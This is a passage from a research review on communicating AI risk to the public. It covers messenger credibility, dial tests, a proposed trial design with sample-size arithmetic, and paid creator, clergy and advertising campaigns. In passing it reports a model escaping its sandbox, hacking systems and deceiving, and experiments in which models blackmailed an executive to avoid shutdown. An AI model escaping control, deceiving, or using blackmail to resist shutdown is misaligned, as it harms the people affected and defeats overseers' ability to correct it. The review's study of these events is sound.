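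The indirect route is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the researchers couldn't randomise who became hopeful after reading the randomly assigned message, and hopeful people may support AI research for other reasons. Hope mattered more for people with high confidence that scientists can work together effectively, and beliefs about AI mattered more for those with low confidence.

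These messages promoted AI, and a campaign about AI risk couldn't honestly copy them by saying that scientists expect a catastrophe. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, and the average was 16.2%. A campaign could truthfully say that the typical researcher puts the chance at about one in twenty. That figure might horrify someone who had never considered the danger, but it would have relieved most of the Harvard audience.

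Experts agree more on priorities. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A friend could mention that statement without defending any particular probability. No experiment has tested whether it would be more convincing from a friend than in a headline.

### When the warning comes from the company

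The most direct evidence on whether warnings from company heads help comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reaction moment by moment. In July 2026, Engagious played conservative and liberal men and women a script arguing that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

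The August script replaced the three men with an account of the recent Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says listeners no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

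The messenger and the evidence changed together, so the tests cannot show whether company leaders are bad messengers. Dropping three distrusted names may have helped, or the incident may have been so striking that the script would have worked just as well with the names left in. Engagious also added an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with one that AI is dehumanising. News coverage in the weeks between the tests may also have mattered. The summary includes no scores or number of participants.

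Four scripts would separate the two main explanations: one with the leaders' warnings, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. If the incident added as much persuasion with the warnings as without them, and the warnings had no effect, then the evidence persuaded listeners. If the script with both persuaded less than the one with only the incident, then citing the leaders weakened the message. Each script would need its own group of randomly assigned listeners, much larger than a focus group.

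The split between liberals and conservatives is another reason not to infer persuasiveness from reputation. In the brand survey described earlier, Republicans viewed OpenAI 12 points more favorably than Democrats did, so conservatives should have been more receptive to Altman's warning. They may like the company because it builds things, and so have little patience when its chief executive warns about the end of the world.

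Older research gives a reason to expect such warnings to work. In 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments from a convicted criminal about the power of the courts. He had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later explained such results by how listeners judge a speaker. Listeners may suspect that his background has slanted his view of the facts, or that he knows the facts and won't report them honestly. Someone who argues against his own interest seems free of both problems.

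For example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that a chief executive would warn the public if the danger were real, and a 10% chance if it were not. His warning is six times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds should rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Now suppose she thinks that warnings are good publicity and that there is a 50% chance he would issue one even if there were no danger. His warning is then only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, and her estimate should rise only to about 12%.

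The warning's credibility therefore depends on whether it seems to go against the speaker's interests. A tobacco executive gains nothing by saying that cigarettes kill, but an AI executive who says that his product could overpower humanity also implies that it is extremely powerful, which may please investors. Hoes and Gilardi note a common criticism that talk of extinction benefits technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm they already do. In the Politico survey, about twice as many people thought that company leaders believed their own warnings as thought the warnings were marketing. Even listeners who think an executive is sincere may wonder why he keeps building a technology he fears.

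Reassurance from a company is even less informative, because listeners expect it whether or not the product is safe. Company leaders may therefore be better at alarming people than at calming them. Costly actions, such as withdrawing a profitable model because it is dangerous, should also persuade more than statements, because few people would call them marketing.

A friend who warns about AI usually has no product to sell, which removes one reason for suspicion. But she also gives up nothing by warning, so she gains no extra credibility from it unless she likes AI or earns a living from it. A cousin who writes software with AI all day and still thinks companies should slow down has a personal tie to the listener and some expertise, and he appears to be arguing against his own interest. Campaigns that look for messengers among people already hostile to technology would overlook him.

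The choice of messenger on catastrophe may matter less than it seems for a campaign that mainly wants new laws. Engagious found in July that focus group participants supported all six safety policies they were shown, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies be able to switch a system off in a crisis. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation." But it is easy to agree with a policy in a focus group, and participants didn't have to rank the policies against other things they wanted.

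### The experiment nobody has run

A trial could directly compare messengers on AI catastrophe. Volunteers would each name five friends who had agreed to take part in research on current affairs. The researchers would then randomly assign each group of five to hear the same three-minute warning from the volunteer who named them, an AI researcher, a journalist or the head of an AI company. A fifth set of groups would hear nothing about AI. Because all the listeners would be volunteers' friends, assigned at random, the sets of groups would be alike on average, and those that heard the warning would differ only in who delivered it.

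The control group would show whether any of the speakers had an effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers were studying subtle differences in wording, and they gave one group a packet of "Doomsday" articles to check that a single reading session could change views at all.

Suppose the main outcome is the share of listeners who say they are very concerned, and that it is around 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

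n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 guards against mistaking chance for an effect, and the 0.84 guards against missing a real one. For a difference of three percentage points, *d* is 0.03 and n is about 4,360.

Friends resemble each other, so five friends provide less information than five strangers. If the correlation between their answers is 0.1, the number of listeners must rise by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, to about 6,100 per group. The full trial with five groups would then need about 30,500 listeners and 6,100 volunteers. Keeping only the friend, researcher and control groups would cut this to about 18,300 listeners.

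| What the trial must detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points, each person assigned separately | 390 |
| 3 points, each person assigned separately | 4,360 |
| 3 points, friends assigned in fives | 6,100 |
| 3 points among those who hear the warning, friends assigned in fives, only half of whom hear it | 24,400 |

The last row is the most worrying, because many volunteers in the election trials never contacted the friends on their lists. If only half of the intended listeners hear the warning, a three-point effect on those who hear it becomes 1.5 points across the whole group, and detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Supervising volunteers closely could save more money than any improvement to the script.

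Assigning each friend separately, so that one could hear the volunteer and another the researcher, would avoid the loss of statistical precision that comes from assigning whole groups. But the friends would probably discuss what they heard, which would blur the difference between the messengers. Assigning whole groups requires more participants but gives a clearer comparison.

A recorded script also removes much of what makes a friend useful, such as answering questions, choosing when to talk and relating the danger to the listener's job or children. The researchers could add a group in which volunteers talk freely, and record them to see how much of the warning they pass on. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested* gives an example in which a complaint about AI companies spending $175 million on elections becomes, by the third retelling, a vague wish to ban companies from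 political donations. But the audience in that example was simulated, and real friends might forget different details or add their own.

Researchers should question listeners immediately and again a month later, because the advantage of a trusted source in the Yale study had faded by then. They should ask how likely listeners think a catastrophe is and how they rank AI among other issues, and give them the chance to write to a legislator. They would also need to survey the people listeners live with, to detect any backlash like the one among neighbours in the Argentine trial.

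## Efforts to recruit messengers on AI risk

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners trained and paid online creators, built advertisements around parents and working people, and wrote teaching materials for clergy. This was a change of strategy. Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

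### Training and paying online creators

The Frame Fellowship brought 11 creators to San Francisco for eight weeks between January and March 2026. Its recruitment notice, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. In return, fellows had to devote 60% of their posts during the programme to AI's effects on society. Posts about workplace automation counted, as did posts about catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. An accepted fellow's funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, listed Manifund among the programme's presenters and the British campaign group ControlAI among its partners.

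One of the founders reported the results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The organisers had picked the fellows from more than 150 applicants. The fellows made over 260 pieces of content, which received an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece on average. Afterwards 60% of the fellows received funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation. Frame began a second, ten-week programme in September. *Meet the Fellows* lists past engagement with AI safety among the qualities the organisers looked for, a criterion that favours people who were already concerned.

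ControlAI pays to reach audiences that other people have built. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The sponsorship reached viewers who trust Hank Green, whose show it is, but Green himself said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

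The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 creator projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute invites applications mainly from creators who already have followers and would discuss AI regularly. Since September it has prioritized content on the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents, and loss of control over advanced systems.

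Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long camp in Berkeley in July 2026 partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked much less of its recruits. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, who lived there rent-free as long as they posted a short video every day on almost any subject. The organisers hoped that some would come to care about AI risk and tell their followers in their own way. Avalon Warren, who has over 1.3 million followers and used to post mostly about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face incident. But the camp's most-viewed video was a joke about texting an ex-boyfriend. Another, with more than 6 million views, answered a criticism of AI by debunking claims about how much water data centres use.

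| Scheme | Who is recruited | Who pays | What recruits must post | What organisers report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Fellowship | Creators with varied backgrounds | Frame and its backers | 60% on AI's effects on society | Output, views, audience growth, later funding |
| ControlAI sponsorship | Established creators | ControlAI | A video on AI | Views |
| Digital Media Accelerator | Mainly creators with followers | Future of Life Institute | Content on AI, with the funding disclosed | Projects funded |
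| Plz Don't Kill Us | New and established creators | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in part | One video a day, on almost anything | Views per dollar, promising people found |

Rewarding messengers for views can distort their warnings. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, said that his video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (roughly, "Who is creating our AI anxiety?"; Huxiu, 2026) points out that the experiment's conditions matter a great deal. Some models blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, but the researchers had blocked almost every acceptable way for the model to avoid a shutdown. Without a threat or a conflict of goals, no model resorted to blackmail. A title is too short to explain these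 conditions, and viewers who trust the channel may never learn about them.

### Whether a creator is an opinion leader

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial tie in a 1956 article about radio and television performers who seemed to chat with each member of the audience. Unlike a friend, a creator doesn't know the viewer, so she can't relate a warning to his job, notice that he looks doubtful, or ask him next week whether he wrote to his senator. He can ignore her without disappointing anyone he knows. If friends' reminders to vote work partly through social pressure, a creator's appeal will have less force, though it may still win attention and seem honest.

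In a commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Brinleigh Murphy-Reuter and Amelia Burke-Garcia (2025) call creators "digital opinion leaders" because people seek them out, whereas institutions push messages at the public. They cite trials in which researchers gave TikTok creators simple guides to the evidence on mental health. The guides led to over half a million additional views of evidence-based content, and viewers' knowledge improved. The commentary doesn't compare creators with other messengers presenting the same material.

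The Decatur study found that someone who is sought out on one subject is not necessarily an opinion leader on another. Warren's followers came to her for fashion, so when she talks about rogue AI agents, she is closer to a mass medium, though an unusually friendly one. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that Veronica Hylak, a Frame fellow who makes videos about "AI psychosis", has received hundreds of messages from people with the condition. At least some viewers approach her about that subject, so she may be an opinion leader for them. For most of her audience she is probably a mass medium, and the two-step flow would begin only when a viewer brought up her video with a friend.

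### Paid advocacy and disclosure

Critics think these schemes manufacture concern. When Plz Don't Kill Us opened for applications, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of AI "doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Huxiu reports that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said a lobbying organisation had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the organisation would not name its funder and had already written the script and chosen the papers she should cite. She refused the offer, and the money cannot be traced from what she said.

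The dispute extends to people with no following. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation that could spend up to $8 million, starting in five states. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, Hardin (2026) promised to spotlight the stories of everyday Americans and quoted Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The announcement gave no measure of success. Huxiu says that a public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos for the campaign and paid them per video, even if they had few followers. Huxiu accepts that Garcia's grief is real but objects that an advertising budget gives one true story more political weight than others.

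Organisers say they are training and supporting people who would otherwise lack the means to speak. Asked whether Plz Don't Kill Us was manufacturing a grassroots movement, one fellow conceded that it fitted "the technical definition", while another said that artists have always needed resources. A useful test is whether a creator who disagrees still gets paid. Hossenfelder's offer would fail this test. Frame required a subject but apparently not a conclusion, and Plz Don't Kill Us required neither. Even so, Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that argued against taking extinction seriously. Fellows may have found their hosts' arguments convincing, or may have kept their doubts to themselves while they were guests.

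The AI industry's allies pay messengers too. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced tracking links in posts on X and concluded that a marketing company had probably paid over 80 influencers to promote articles about AI, most of them favourable to the industry. Only three of the articles urged caution about AI, and most of the posts didn't mention payment. The company declined to comment. Viewers therefore can't assume that creators who praise AI are more independent than those who warn about it.

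The Future of Life Institute requires creators to disclose its support. Research on product advertising generally finds that people are more likely to recognise a post as advertising, and trust it somewhat less, when it carries a sponsorship label. Trust may fall less when the sponsor is a charity with nothing to sell, or more when viewers had thought the creator was confiding a personal fear. Creators who hide the payment avoid this loss of trust only until someone discovers it.

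None of these schemes seems to have reported testing how disclosing a sponsor affects viewers. Researchers could randomly assign viewers to see the same video with no label, a label naming the institute, or a label naming an AI company, and measure their concern about AI and trust in the creator. They could then reveal the sponsor to the viewers who saw no label and question them again, to find out how much trust creators lose when viewers learn about the sponsor later.

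### Clergy and congregations

Pastors already have an audience that knows them and meets every week, while creators must build one. Karen Maria Alston founded Hokmah to involve faith institutions in decisions about AI, arguing that no company or funder could buy or copy the networks of trust these institutions have built over generations. In *Introducing Hokmah*, she wrote that she had deliberately slowed the project to test its method. So far, Hokmah offers a reason to work through congregations but no measurements of its effect.

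The Future of Life Institute is funding a more detailed plan by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and its partner AI and Faith. The two partners are preparing lessons for clergy, along with discussion guides and short videos for congregations. IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes pilots in evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques in the San Francisco Bay Area and around Seattle. The planned lessons cover how AI works, its safety and ethics, and its power to persuade or manipulate believers, all of which clergy could teach without raising the possibility of extinction.

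The Future of Life Institute's other religious grants include support for a conference hosted by Latter-day Saints and training for ministry leaders through the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website. This creates a risk of the persuasion bias described earlier, since a churchgoer might hear similar warnings from her pastor, a favourite YouTuber and a television advertisement without knowing that one institute helped pay for all three.

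Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is not known how many parish priests have preached on it. IST's *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* describes a two-day gathering of organisations that responded to the encyclical. IST planned to continue the discussion in its pilots afterwards, but these are in evangelical churches and mosques, so they will reveal little about Catholic parishes. A survey of priests could establish whether they had raised AI with parishioners, and whether they spoke about human dignity and work or about machines escaping control.

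### An AI counterpart to Climate Outreach

Climate Outreach is a British charity that studies what different parts of the public value and whom they trust, offers free advice based on its findings, and trains messengers to use it. Its main study, which began with a survey of 10,385 people, divides Britons into seven groups by their values rather than by age or income. Ben Matthews, who co-founded a marketing agency for non-profits, has proposed an AI counterpart called Common Signals. It would take no position on AI and would share its findings with both people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction.

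On Manifund, Matthews sought $58,000 for a pilot survey of about 2,000 American adults, or at least $12,000 for a smaller version. Respondents would react to messages about AI and say whom they trust to deliver them. Matthews promised to set his analysis in advance and to publish the results even if they showed no difference between groups. The appeal had no bids in August 2026, and he does not seem to have received funding or produced results since.

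Matthews presents the pilot as a test of which trusted messengers change how people understand AI. But the plan would test only messages for their effect on understanding. For messengers, it includes only questions about trust, so it would add another trust rating to those that Edelman and others have collected.

The sample is also small for its main purpose, comparing groups. If the pilot used seven groups, as in Britain, each would have about 286 people. If half of each group read one message and half read another, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more within a group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. A comparison of two messengers delivering the same message could use the full sample and detect differences of about 6 points. Randomly varying the named messenger would add little to the cost and would test whether the messenger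 changes people's responses, which trust ratings alone can't establish.

### Whether to address policymakers instead

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that the public is the right audience, because relatively few officials and legislators decide AI policy and experts can brief them directly. Matthews concedes that public opinion does not directly affect legislation. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that economic elites had far more influence on American policy than average citizens did. But a review by Paul Burstein found that public opinion does affect policy, and that its effect grows as an issue becomes more prominent.

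Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown anyway. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that most people share these concerns but don't yet care enough about them. He says politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, and would act if AI became one of the country's top priorities. His list of ways to help therefore starts with telling friends, family and colleagues about the risk.

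Wiblin also says that attitudes have already shifted in a cascade as more people have spoken up, though news about rogue AI agents could also explain the shift. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim argues more modestly that public anger may be the only way to get catastrophic risks considered, because he thinks it optimistic to expect strong rules from technical experts in the current political climate. He doubts that the coalition behind this anger will hold.

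Wiblin notes that elected representatives take personal contact from constituents seriously, so someone who persuades a worried friend to visit her representative's office also reaches a policymaker. The case for public messengers is stronger when they prompt such visits than when they make another explanatory video for people who are already uneasy.

### Views, attendance and testimonials

Organisers have used views and viewing time to judge value for money. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Another proposal on Manifund projected 11 to 14 million views from 100 creators for $55,000, or $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for traditional advertising. A view shows only that a platform delivered a video, so view counts don't show how many different people watched, for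 how long, or how worried they were beforehand.

A video with a low cost per view can still have a high cost per changed mind. If a creator's video costs half a cent per view and changes one mind per 10,000 views, each changed mind costs $50. If an advertisement costs two cents per view but changes one mind per 1,000 views, each changed mind costs $20. These persuasion rates are invented because none of the schemes has published a real one.

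Protest attendance is better evidence of action than video views, since attending a protest takes more effort than watching a video. Michael Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organised a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But the crowd included Nate Soares and others who had worried about AI for years, so its size doesn't show how many people the organisers had newly persuaded to act. Asking protesters how they heard about the event, and whether they had attended one before, would give a rough idea of that number.

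Frame's published testimonials come from its fellows and from established creators. They are reasonable evidence that participants valued the training, but they don't address viewers' beliefs. The growth in fellows' audiences is also hard to interpret, because the organisers chose promising people whose audiences might have grown anyway. With more than 150 applicants for 11 places, Frame could have chosen the fellows at random from a shortlist and tracked those who were not selected. With so few creators, this comparison could detect only a large difference in growth, but surveying both groups' followers before and after the fellowship would begin to measure concern about AI.
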